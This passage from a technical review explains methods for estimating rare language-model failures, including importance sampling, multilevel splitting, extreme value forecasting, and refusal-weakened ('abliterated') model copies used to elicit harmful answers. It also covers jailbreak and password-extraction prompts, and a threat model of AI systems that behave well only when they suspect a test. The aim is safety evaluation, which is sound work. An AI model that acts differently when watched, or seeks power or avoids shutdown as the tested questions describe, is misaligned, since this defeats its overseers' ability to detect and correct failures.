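Models can also be unreliable at putting probabilities into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions about floods, cancer, restaurants and other subjects. The models had to describe each prediction with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again, but they didn't reliably use stronger phrases for higher probabilities, and the subject alone could affect their choices. Stating the most likely probability outright reduced the effect of the subject, but the models still didn't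 reliably match stronger phrases to higher probabilities. Most of the models were small, and the lowest probability in the study was 5%.

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested how 15 model configurations change a probability when they receive new information. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly after news of a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang introduced the new information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". On average, every configuration moved its estimates in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of them, the "learned" wording moved estimates clearly further, by 2 to 9 points. Some difference is reasonable because hearsay deserves less weight than fact, but we can't tell how large it should be because the data don't include correct probabilities.

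Jhang also compared asking for one number with asking for five possible numbers, each with a weight, and taking their weighted average. The five-number format reduced the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. For everyday questions, that may correct a tendency to answer 0 or 100 too often. For a very rare event, the average could depend almost entirely on the weight given to the highest number. If a model gives 90% of the weight to one in a million and 10% to one in a hundred, the average is about one in a thousand. This average is right if the 10% reflects real doubt, but it is a thousand times too high if the true chance is one in a million and the model added the higher number only to fill out the list.

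## Estimating rare model failures by directed sampling

Counting how often a model fails gives a reference probability of failure, but plain sampling needs about 100 million runs to measure a one-in-a-million rate to within 10%. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting, both long established in statistics and engineering, can reach the same precision with far fewer runs by directing the sampling towards failures and then correcting the estimate for this.

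### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws cases from a substitute distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common. Write p(x) for the original probability of a case x, q(x) for its probability under the proposal, and f(x) for the test result, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is then

Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over cases from the proposal, with each failure counting p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. If the proposal makes a particular failure a thousand times more common, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every failure the original distribution can.

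For example, a standard normal variable exceeds 5 with a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling would need about 350 million draws to estimate this to within 10%. A tester could instead draw from a normal distribution centred on 5, where half the draws exceed 5. The weight of a draw x is the ratio of the two bell curves,

e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−5)²/2) = e^(12.5 − 5x),

which is about 3.7 millionths at x = 5 and 25 billionths at x = 6.

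The number of draws needed depends on how much the weights vary. If draws below 5 count as zero, the average squared weight is e²⁵ times the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 10. This is 5.5 × 10⁻¹³, or 6.7 times the square of the probability being estimated. The relative variance of a single draw is therefore 6.7 − 1 = 5.7, and averaging n draws divides it by n. A 10% error corresponds to a relative variance of 0.01, so about 570 draws are enough.

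A proposal that produces more failures isn't always better:

| Centre of the proposal | Share of draws above 5 | Draws for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 0.00003% | 350 million |
| 3 | 2.3% | 6,000 |
| 5 | 50% | 570 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 46,000 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 120 million |

When a standard normal variable exceeds 5, it usually does so only slightly. A proposal distribution centred on 10 rarely produces values just above 5, and the few it does produce have far larger weights than typical draws, so the estimate varies greatly from one run to the next. A good proposal has to make failures common while keeping them similar to those that would really occur.

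### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't need a substitute distribution, but it does need a score that shows how close each case came to failing. With stages of 1/10, it works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 cases from the original distribution, score them, and set a threshold that the top 100 exceed.
2. Discard the other 900 and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 cases again.
3. Change each copy at random many times, rejecting any change that takes it below the threshold. The rule for accepting changes has to preserve the original distribution's proportions above the threshold.
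4. Set a new threshold that the top 100 exceed, and repeat until the threshold reaches the failure itself.

Any case above a later threshold is also above the earlier ones. If the sixth threshold, L₆, is the point of failure, and S is the score, the failure probability is therefore

P(S > L₁) × P(S > L₂ | S > L₁) × … × P(S > L₆ | S > L₅) = (1/10)⁶,

or one in a million. For a standard normal variable, the six thresholds would be 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75.

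If the N cases in each stage were independent, each stage would add a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N, so six stages would add 54/N. A thousand cases per stage would then give an error of about 23%. Reducing the error to 10% would take 5,400 cases per stage, or 32,400 in all, compared with 100 million for ordinary random sampling. For a one-in-a-billion event, the same 10% error would take nine stages and about 73,000 cases, compared with 100 billion. In practice the method takes more computation than this, because copies of the same survivor remain similar until they have changed many times.

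### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton's benchmark, whose reference values come from 4.3 billion runs, measures how well such methods work on small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs come from eight distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, Spanish words and fragments of Python code, with each token chosen independently of the others. For nearly every combination of model and distribution, the methods estimate how often each of 256 target tokens would be the model's top choice. Each method could use about 65,536 runs, in which even a target with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would appear less than once on average.

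Two of the methods are importance samplers that search for inputs leading to the target token. The first, ITGIS, estimates how much each possible token in each position tends to raise the target's logit, and makes the helpful ones more common. It treats positions separately, so it can miss a target that depends on a combination, such as the last two tokens being the same. The second, MHIS, takes a random walk through complete inputs, replacing one token at a time and favoring inputs that give the target a high logit.

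Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with the model's internal state instead of searching for inputs. Just before the model outputs a token, this state is a list of 512 numbers, called an activation, that determines which token it outputs. QLD records the activations for 65,536 ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts. The first part is how far the activation points in a direction that favours the target, and the second is everything else. QLD then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, to make 4.3 billion synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. Sorting the first parts makes it possible to count those that would produce the target without checking each pair.

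QLD helps most when the rare event requires both parts to be unusual at once. In a simple example with two normal variables that contribute equally, QLD needs about 32,000 samples to detect a one-in-a-billion event. If one variable counts twice as much as the other, it needs about 100,000. If one variable alone determines the outcome, QLD does no better than plain sampling.

A fourth method simply fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The table converts Wu and Hilton's squared errors on a logarithmic scale into typical factors, so 5 means that estimates were typically five times too high or too low:

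| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number for every target | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The importance samplers gave the most accurate estimates, with MHIS best on the largest model. Wu and Hilton think MHIS did best there because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Which sampler was more accurate also depended on the inputs. On the four-layer model, MHIS was typically off by a factor of 2.7 for prompts following the pattern "A for American R for Return", compared with 8.5 for ITGIS. For Spanish words, MHIS was typically off by a factor of 9.0 and ITGIS by 6.4.

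QLD's main problem is that it assumes its two parts are independent. The method ensures that they are uncorrelated, but both could still tend to be extreme on the same inputs. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved but levelled off at a worse score than the importance samplers.

The test is also far from a realistic safety problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that developers could easily filter out a single dangerous token. They worry more about long answers and about plans that a model carries out in the world.

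### Splitting activations and a change of winner

The factors in that table make the methods look more accurate than their raw estimates were, because Wu and Hilton's fitted formula replaced the importance samplers' many zeros with small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu scored the methods on the same benchmark without this correction, using their Shifted-Power Bregman loss. The importance samplers then did worse than QLD, largely because they often found no input that produced the rarest targets. A fix to the public QLD code also improved QLD's results.

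Parulekar and Liu then added a splitting method, GA-AMLS, that works on activations instead of text. A small change to an activation shifts the output gradually, whereas replacing a word can shift it abruptly. The method starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and scores each by how far the target's logit is above or below the highest other logit. At each stage it keeps roughly the top 40%, copies them, and proposes 900 small random moves for each copy. A one-in-a-billion target takes about 23 stages. The moves follow a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to real activations, because the true distribution has no known formula.

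The winner then depended on whether the loss treated over- and underestimates about equally (α = 1.5) or penalized large underestimates far more (α = 2). Lower losses are better:

| Method | α = 1.5: one / two / four layers | α = 2: one / two / four layers |
|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 / 443 / 707 | 83,800 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,017 / 857 |
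| GA-AMLS | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |

QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its estimates are more scattered, and a few are far too low. With α = 1.5, GA-AMLS does clearly better than QLD on two models and matches it on the third. With α = 2, it does worse than QLD on all three because of those few low estimates.

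A developer who is most worried about underestimating the risk might therefore prefer QLD, which tends to overestimate, although it can still underestimate. Most of its loss of 2,017 on the two-layer model comes from hexadecimal inputs, where some of its estimates must have been far too low. The evidence for GA-AMLS at α = 1.5 is also weaker than it appears in the table. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the least reliable reference values, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD, particularly on the two-layer model.

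They also ran both methods five times on 264 targets, some of which they had chosen because GA-AMLS had badly underestimated them. Repeated GA-AMLS estimates for the same target typically differed by less than 30%. This consistency is little evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the spread of errors between targets ranged from a factor of about 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the inputs.

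The fitted distribution probably caused many of the worst errors. In a test on 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, 11 of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low when a normal distribution replaced the usual heavy-tailed one, and none were when the tail was even heavier than usual. GA-AMLS also takes several minutes per target on these tiny models, 300 to 400 times as long as QLD.

### From single tokens to whole answers

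When a model writes a whole answer, chance in its choice of words also affects whether the answer is harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five open models without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When it sampled tokens at random and answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

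Angell and colleagues wanted to estimate each question's elicitation probability, the chance that it draws a harmful answer, with fewer attempts. They made an unsafe version of each model by weakening the part of its activations associated with refusing. The unsafe version writes an answer, a separate judge model decides whether it is harmful, and the original model calculates how likely it would have been to write exactly the same text. If the original is 10,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/10,000.

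If the refusals are weakened too much, the unsafe version writes answers that the original almost never would, and the estimate becomes noisy, as it did for the normal distribution centred on 10. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the two models' word choices and let the original take over after a certain number of tokens. They chose the settings with an automated search on a tenth of the questions. The method's estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling, and it used a tenth as many samples. For flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless questions, it needed about a twentieth as many.

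Directed sampling could also be used to test whether a model can state small probabilities. Angell and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities for 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions. A developer could ask a model to predict these probabilities and compare its answers with the estimates, at least in the range where the estimates are known to be reliable. The test would be hard because rewording a question can change the probability substantially. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero, but it was 14% for the most harmful rewording.

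Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, looked for unusual endings to one fixed opening about an animal in a forest. They used TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and again the only randomness was in the choice of words. Their two rare events were a story with an extreme readability score, such as a story suited to university students, and a story with an extremely high or low probability under the model.

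Dorman and colleagues' method favours extreme stories by multiplying each story's probability by e^(−λS), where S is the story's score and λ sets the strength and direction of the bias. To sample from this distribution, the program repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the result. They ran this with ten positive and ten negative values of λ, then pooled all the stories and reweighted them to recover the original probabilities, as in importance sampling.

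Plain sampling had the same budget of about 420 million tokens, enough for 4.2 million stories, but the biased method reached probabilities several orders of magnitude lower. Many of the rare stories that were hardest to read were unsophisticated and just repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times. The model gave such text a surprisingly high probability, considering how little the text resembled the training stories.

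### Models behind a commercial interface

The methods described so far all need a model's internal numbers or token probabilities, which companies often keep private. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., September 2026) applied multilevel splitting using only prompts and responses. It estimated how often answers ran past a length limit or degenerated into repetition, both of which waste computing power.

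Here the randomness comes mainly from the prompt. A program draws 200 random numbers and uses a small open model's vocabulary to turn them into 40 tokens of text. Small changes to the numbers produce related prompts, so splitting can gradually move towards prompts that produce longer or more repetitive answers. The open models always output the most likely next token, but the commercial ones used their normal random settings, so their estimates also reflect chance in the choice of words.

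For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers exceeded 878 tokens. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last group, 33.5% of answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 responses. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 to match the precision that splitting would have if the cases in each stage were independent. Since they aren't, the true saving is smaller than this factor of 28. The lowest estimate for a commercial model was 0.00023, for the same model on a medium setting and with a limit of 6,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens much more often, in about 1.3% of cases.

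Eshra and colleagues present these estimates as a way to compare models on the same prompts. They aren't failure rates for ordinary use. The prompts were so odd that Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of them at first. Some estimates also depended heavily on which small model generated the prompts. For example, Qwen3.8-27B had a 5% chance of extreme repetition with one set of prompts and a 0.09% chance with another.

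### How far down the checks go

The methods for whole answers can estimate probabilities too low for plain sampling to measure, which makes their lowest estimates hard to check. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 plain samples per question. One harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with a true probability from about 2.5 in a million to 560 in a million, so the comparison is little help in checking estimates below one in 10,000. They nevertheless report an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, which is 20 million times below that level.

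The comparison also left out questions for which plain sampling found no harmful answers. Suppose a question's true probability of a harmful answer is one in 100,000. Plain sampling would find a harmful answer, and the question would enter the comparison, only about 10% of the time. In those cases the plain estimate would be at least ten times too high, so a correct importance-sampling estimate would look too low.

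Dorman and colleagues had no independent reference for their rarest stories. They compared the results of their full runs with those from the first half of each run. In the tails, some estimates changed by almost as much as their value, and they concluded that these estimates were probably right to within an order of magnitude. That check compares the sampler only with itself, and a method can give consistent results that are badly wrong, as the repeated runs on the single-token benchmark show.

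Eshra and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling in four configurations, running their method five times in each. In every configuration, the average estimate fell within plain sampling's 95% confidence interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons covered.

Of these studies, only the single-token benchmark has reference values down to one in a billion. The best methods on that benchmark were typically off by a factor of four to six, even with help from the fitted formula. Directed sampling could therefore help show whether a probability that a model reports as "one in a million" should have been "one in a thousand", but nobody has shown that it can do so reliably for whole answers.

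### Failures the sampler never visits

Suppose a failure occurs when a standard normal variable is above 5 or below −5. The true probability is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, but a tester who knows only about the upper range might again draw from a normal distribution centred on 5. A draw below −5 would then appear about once in 10²³ attempts. The method is still right on average, because such a draw would have a weight of at least 10¹⁶. In practice the tester will never see one, so they will report about half the true probability, with an apparent error of only 10%.

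Splitting fails in the same way if its score leads towards one kind of failure and away from another. It can also fail when there are no intermediate stages to find. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular nine-digit code. A prompt with eight correct digits may look no more dangerous than any other. Dorman and colleagues note that when the property of interest is mostly absent, testers need a substitute score that rises smoothly and correlates with it. Testers who don't know the trigger wouldn't know what that score should measure.

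Blending in the original model, as Angell and colleagues did, ensures that the proposal can produce any answer the original can, but this guarantee may have little practical value. If the original model has half the weight in choosing each of 100 tokens, the blend could still be up to 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely than the original to write a given answer. The estimate also misses any harm that a judge model fails to recognise, because the judge counts it as zero.

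Plain sampling can put an upper bound on the probability of failures that the directed search missed. If 10,000 ordinary runs contain no failure of an unfamiliar kind, the combined probability of all such failures is below about one in 3,300 with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. That bound is about 300 times higher than one in a million. Directed sampling is therefore much better at showing that a failure rate is at least one in a million than at showing that it is at most one in a million. Showing that the rate is that low takes either about three million ordinary runs without a failure or a good reason to think that the search could reach every important kind of failure.

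Developers already test models by searching for harmful inputs. Wu and Hilton point out that any such search can become an importance sampler if the tester can calculate the weights. The estimate then misses the same failures as the search. GA-AMLS and QLD avoid this problem because they don't need to find an input that causes the failure. But they can count activations that no real text would produce, and can miss failures if their assumptions about activations are wrong.

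Wu and Hilton give an extreme example of why it might still be worth estimating the probability of failures without finding any. In their example, a model computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 seemingly random bits. Finding an input that produces one chosen output is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. But anyone who treats the output as random can immediately estimate the probability as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

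## Extrapolating to failures too rare to sample

Suppose a developer has tested 1,000 queries without a failure and wants to know how likely the worst of the next million is to cause one. The test can still help if the developer measures each query's probability of causing a failure, because a query with a one-in-100,000 chance is much riskier than one with a one-in-a-billion chance, even if neither caused a failure in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and of values beyond high thresholds, provides a way to extrapolate from these probabilities to ones higher than any measured.

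### From a thousand queries to a million

Jones and colleagues apply this to language models in five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, one in a thousand −1.9, and one half 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score counts as one in 1,000, the second highest as two in 1,000, and so on.
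4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score at which S falls to 1/n, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from a theorem that, for many kinds of distribution, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three distributions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has an upper tail that thins out exponentially, so the logarithm of S falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores behave this way by analogy with the steady improvement of language models as training grows, so the assumption has to be judged by how accurate the forecasts are.

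If the line is right, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, it shrinks by a quarter:

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query causes a failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

The same line also gives the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. That chance can be high even if no single query is very likely to cause a failure.

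Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. For misuse, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most of these tests, a failure meant producing one particular harmful sentence or a keyword within it, because they could compute the chance of such text directly from the model's token probabilities, however small it was. For misaligned actions, they wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give an assistant its role. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to pick the worse of two answers to questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

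They forecast from 100 to 1,000 queries up to as many as 90,000, or 500,000 for the chance of any failure. The table converts their average errors on a logarithmic scale into factors, and compares the method with fitting a bell curve to all the scores:

| Behaviour | Quantity forecast | Error, line through top ten | Error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence | Risk of the worst query | 50 | 250 |
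| Harmful sentence | Chance of any failure | 20 | 330 |
| Harmful keyword | Share of queries above a set risk | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misaligned answer | Risk of the worst system prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned answer | Share of system prompts above a set risk | 11 | 13,000 |

Those forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have been off by factors in the thousands. With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The very small errors for misaligned answers are less impressive because the probabilities there were mostly large.

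One particular sentence also poorly represents all the ways of giving harmful help. In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for the keyword anywhere in the answer. Their forecasts of the worst query's risk were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. But sampling 500 answers can't measure a probability much below one in 500, and these deployments had at most 10,000 queries.

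Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries. Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, but their tests covered increases of at most 900-fold. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which would not be true if an attacker adapted to the model.

### Why the forecasts tend to be too high

In the misuse tests, the forecast for the worst query was too low only 34% of the time. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method tends to overpredict even when the scores have a perfectly exponential tail.

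The highest scores in the test set cause the problem. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the level that one query in 1,000 exceeds. If the tail is exponential, the highest score is on average 0.58 tail widths above that level, where a tail width is the distance over which S falls by a factor of e (about 2.7). The tenth-highest score is on average only 0.05 tail widths above the level assigned to it. This difference tilts the fitted line towards higher scores, and random scatter among the ten scores tilts it further.

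For deployments 10, 100 and 1,000 times as large as the test, the forecast overshoots the actual highest score by an average of 0.8, 1.5 and 2.3 tail widths. In the invented example, if the worst of 100,000 queries had a 1 in 2,400 chance of causing a failure, an overshoot of 1.5 widths would make the forecast about 1 in 600. For a test of 1,000 queries and a deployment of a billion, the average overshoot would be about 4.5 widths.

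Real tails aren't perfectly exponential. If a tail thins out faster than an exponential, the overshoot gets worse, and if it thins out more slowly, the two errors partly cancel. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, using measures such as reply length and text toxicity. Extrapolating from 5,000 conversations to 50,000, they found average errors from 0.66 widths too low to 2.46 too high, depending on the measure, so no single correction would have fixed them all.

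### The cluster that the test missed

Overprediction is usually the safer mistake. The method can fail in the other direction when a rare cluster of queries, such as a new style of jailbreak, is far more dangerous than the rest. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to such a cluster. The chance that a test of 1,000 queries includes none of them is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%.

If 1 in 10,000 queries is of a rare type, a deployment of 100,000 queries will include ten of them on average, and the chance that it includes none is only 1 in 22,000. If each has a 50% chance of causing a failure, the developer should expect about five failures. But a line fitted to the other queries might still give the worst query an estimated failure probability of 1 in 2,400, and the test scores would not reveal the mistake.

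Enlarging the test helps only slowly. A test of 30,000 queries has a 95% chance of including at least one from the cluster. But when only a few of the top ten scores come from the cluster, the fitted line depends heavily on exactly how many do. For the line to describe the cluster reliably, all ten scores should come from it, which takes well over 100,000 queries, more than the deployment itself will receive.

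### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to change the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. (The tail penalty of Wessel and colleagues improved the model that was making the forecasts.) At each training step, a program randomly splits a pool of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set. It fits the line to the ten highest test scores and extrapolates to the riskiest deployment queries. The loss is

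Σ wⱼ (forecast for rank j − actual value at rank j)²,

where rank 1 is the riskiest deployment query. The weights wⱼ give equal importance to each tenfold range of deployment sizes. Training then adjusts the model to reduce this loss. The program makes a new split at every step because, with a fixed split, the model learned to raise its scores on those particular test queries and the improvement didn't carry over.

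With this loss alone, the model can correct a forecast that is too high by failing more often, and Schwarzer and Niekum found that training often had this effect. They therefore added a mask that discards any part of the update that would raise a query's risk. A deployment query influences training only when its forecast was too low, and the direct way to fix that error is to lower the query's risk. A similar rule covers the ten test queries. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

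In their first experiment, they gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, a one-token password and told it never to reveal the password. They defined the risk as the probability that the model's next token would be the password. About 0.3% of the prompts contained text that an algorithm had optimised to extract the password, and the rest used ordinary jailbreaks. Most tests of 44 prompts contained none of the optimised prompts, while a deployment of 891 prompts contained about three.

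On passwords that the model hadn't seen in training, the typical error in forecasting the riskiest prompt's chance of extracting the password fell from a factor of about 57 to 1.8, about a 60-fold improvement in squared error. Ordinary safety training on the same prompts and a simple rescaling of the original forecasts each gave less than a 20-fold improvement. Both kinds of training made the riskiest prompt about 40 orders of magnitude less likely to extract the password, but ordinary training changed the model's responses to unrelated conversations more than 100 times as much as the other kind did.

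Training improved forecasts much less on Qwen3-8B, a larger model. In three runs, the squared error fell by a factor of only 1.4 on average, and the typical error went from a factor of about 12 to 9. Training still made failures far rarer, and the riskiest prompt became about 53 orders of magnitude less likely to cause a failure.

The second experiment used a program that finds its way across an 8 × 8 grid. About 1.5 layouts in 1,000 were full of traps, and the forecasts went from 96 layouts to 1,920. Risk here meant how far the program's expected score fell short of the best possible one. The table shows improvements over the original program:

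| Method | Squared forecast error | The same, after rescaling forecasts | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1× | 6× | 1× |
| Ordinary training to reduce risk | 15× | 26× | 2.6× |
| Training for predictable failures | 14× | 52× | 3.5× |

In both experiments, the training pool included examples of the rare cluster, so the final evaluation used new passwords and layouts but familiar kinds of danger. A developer who has never thought of a particular kind of jailbreak would leave it out of both the training pool and the test, and these experiments don't show that the training would help with it.

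### Making the failure common first

A tester can also take a single query and extrapolate from an unsafe model to a safe one, rather than from few queries to many. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, did this with Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy, which lacks the part of its activations associated with refusing. To choose each token, their program mixes the two models' logits rather than their weights, with a share α from the original and 1 − α from the unsafe copy.

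The program starts near the original model and moves towards the unsafe copy until at least half of the answers comply with the harmful request. It then moves back, sampling up to 100 answers at each step, until none comply. Pernice and Aranguri observed that the logarithm of the compliance rate is roughly linear in α when compliance is below 50%. If the rate were 10% at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, extending the line to the original model, at α = 1, would give a rate of one in 100,000.

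They tested this on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row, trying to pick out the ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did this as well as plain sampling that used up to 30 times as many answers. It also beat importance sampling, although their version of importance sampling drew only from the fully unsafe copy, without the blending that Angell and colleagues used. But sorting requests into two groups doesn't show whether the estimated rates are accurate.

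Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, did check the rates. Their method needs two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. It reverses the change that training made to the token probabilities, then keeps going in the same direction. If training halved the odds of a risky token against a safe one, each step back doubles them. The first step recovers the earlier model, and further steps produce models that fail more often than either version.

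The method estimates the slope of the line from just one of these models. For each failed answer, the token probabilities show how quickly that exact answer would become less likely on the way back to the safe model. Averaging these rates over the failed answers gives an estimate of how quickly the logarithm of the whole failure rate falls. The program chooses which model to sample by measuring how far each one's answers have drifted from the earlier model's, so no one has to judge any answers at that stage.

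In one example, Qwen3-8B had learned to compare secret passwords in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. Going 5.5 steps back from the safe model gave 124 failures in 1,024 answers, or 12%. If the slope were 1.5 per step, the estimate for the safe model would be

0.12 × e^(−1.5 × 5.5) ≈ 0.00003,

or about three in 100,000. An error of 10% in the slope would change this by a factor of 2.3, so a long extrapolation needs an accurate slope.

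The extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count for 37 of 41 failure rates. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. Each estimate used 1,024 judged answers, plus about 2,600 unjudged ones for the short pieces of code that made up most of the test. Direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of answers. The largest errors were on longer functions, which can fail in several ways. One estimate was eight times too low and another was five times too high. Importance sampling did worse on some of these functions because the amplified model rarely produced the kinds of failure that the safe model did. In one case, the importance sampling estimate was 77 times too low, while the extrapolated estimate was 1.3 times too high.

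For the tasks that Reichherzer and colleagues studied, such estimates could serve as reference probabilities for scoring a model's stated probability of its own failure. The evidence covers one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code, and the lowest probability it covers is more than ten times one in a million. The method also depends on safety training having changed how often the failure occurs. If it didn't, reversing the training may not make the failure more common.

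### Calculating the probability without samples

All these methods require running the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues for calculating the probability of a catastrophe from the network itself, without finding an input that causes one.

The argument is mainly about AI systems that behave well only while they suspect a test. Such a system would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so it would have a small chance of acting catastrophically during the test. A harmless system's chance would be far smaller, because a catastrophic plan is too complicated to produce by accident. Even a rough estimate of this chance could therefore be enough to distinguish the two kinds of system, provided that some program can recognise a catastrophic action.

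Suppose such a program raises the alarm only when 20 features of an action are all extreme. If each is extreme one time in 100 and they are independent, the chance of an alarm is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody could measure that by sampling, but it is easy to measure how often each feature is extreme.

To apply this idea to a whole network, the Center starts with a distribution of inputs, such as a bell curve. It estimates the distribution of activations after the first layer, uses that to estimate the distribution after the second, and continues to the output. The Center also explains how this can go wrong. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks whether the two answers match. They always match, but a method that doesn't keep track of how the first answer was computed will treat the answers as independent coin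 tosses and estimate a 50% chance of a match.

In 2024 the Center had not yet beaten importance sampling with this approach. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) made it work for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are much simpler than language models. An MLP alternates between taking weighted sums of its inputs and applying a fixed function to each result. The study used untrained networks with random weights.

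The method describes the activations with numbers called cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many weakly related terms, so the activations stay close to a bell curve and a few orders of cumulants are enough to describe them. The method calculates how each layer changes the cumulants and gets its answer from those of the output.

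Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, this takes less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks whose fixed functions are polynomials, but the experiments used a more common function. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four, using the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling.

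The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the chance that a value in the last hidden layer would exceed 3, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For probabilities around one in 570,000, the typical error was below 30%, even though that many samples would almost never include the event. The method still beat the alternatives for probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million. So for these networks, it can distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million without observing the event.

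Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, developers can also use it as a training loss. This would let them reduce the chance of a disaster that never occurs in the training data. In a first trial, Wu and colleagues used this approach to train a small network to imitate another random one. The approach worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees apply only to random networks and training makes a network less random.

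### Whether this can work for trained models

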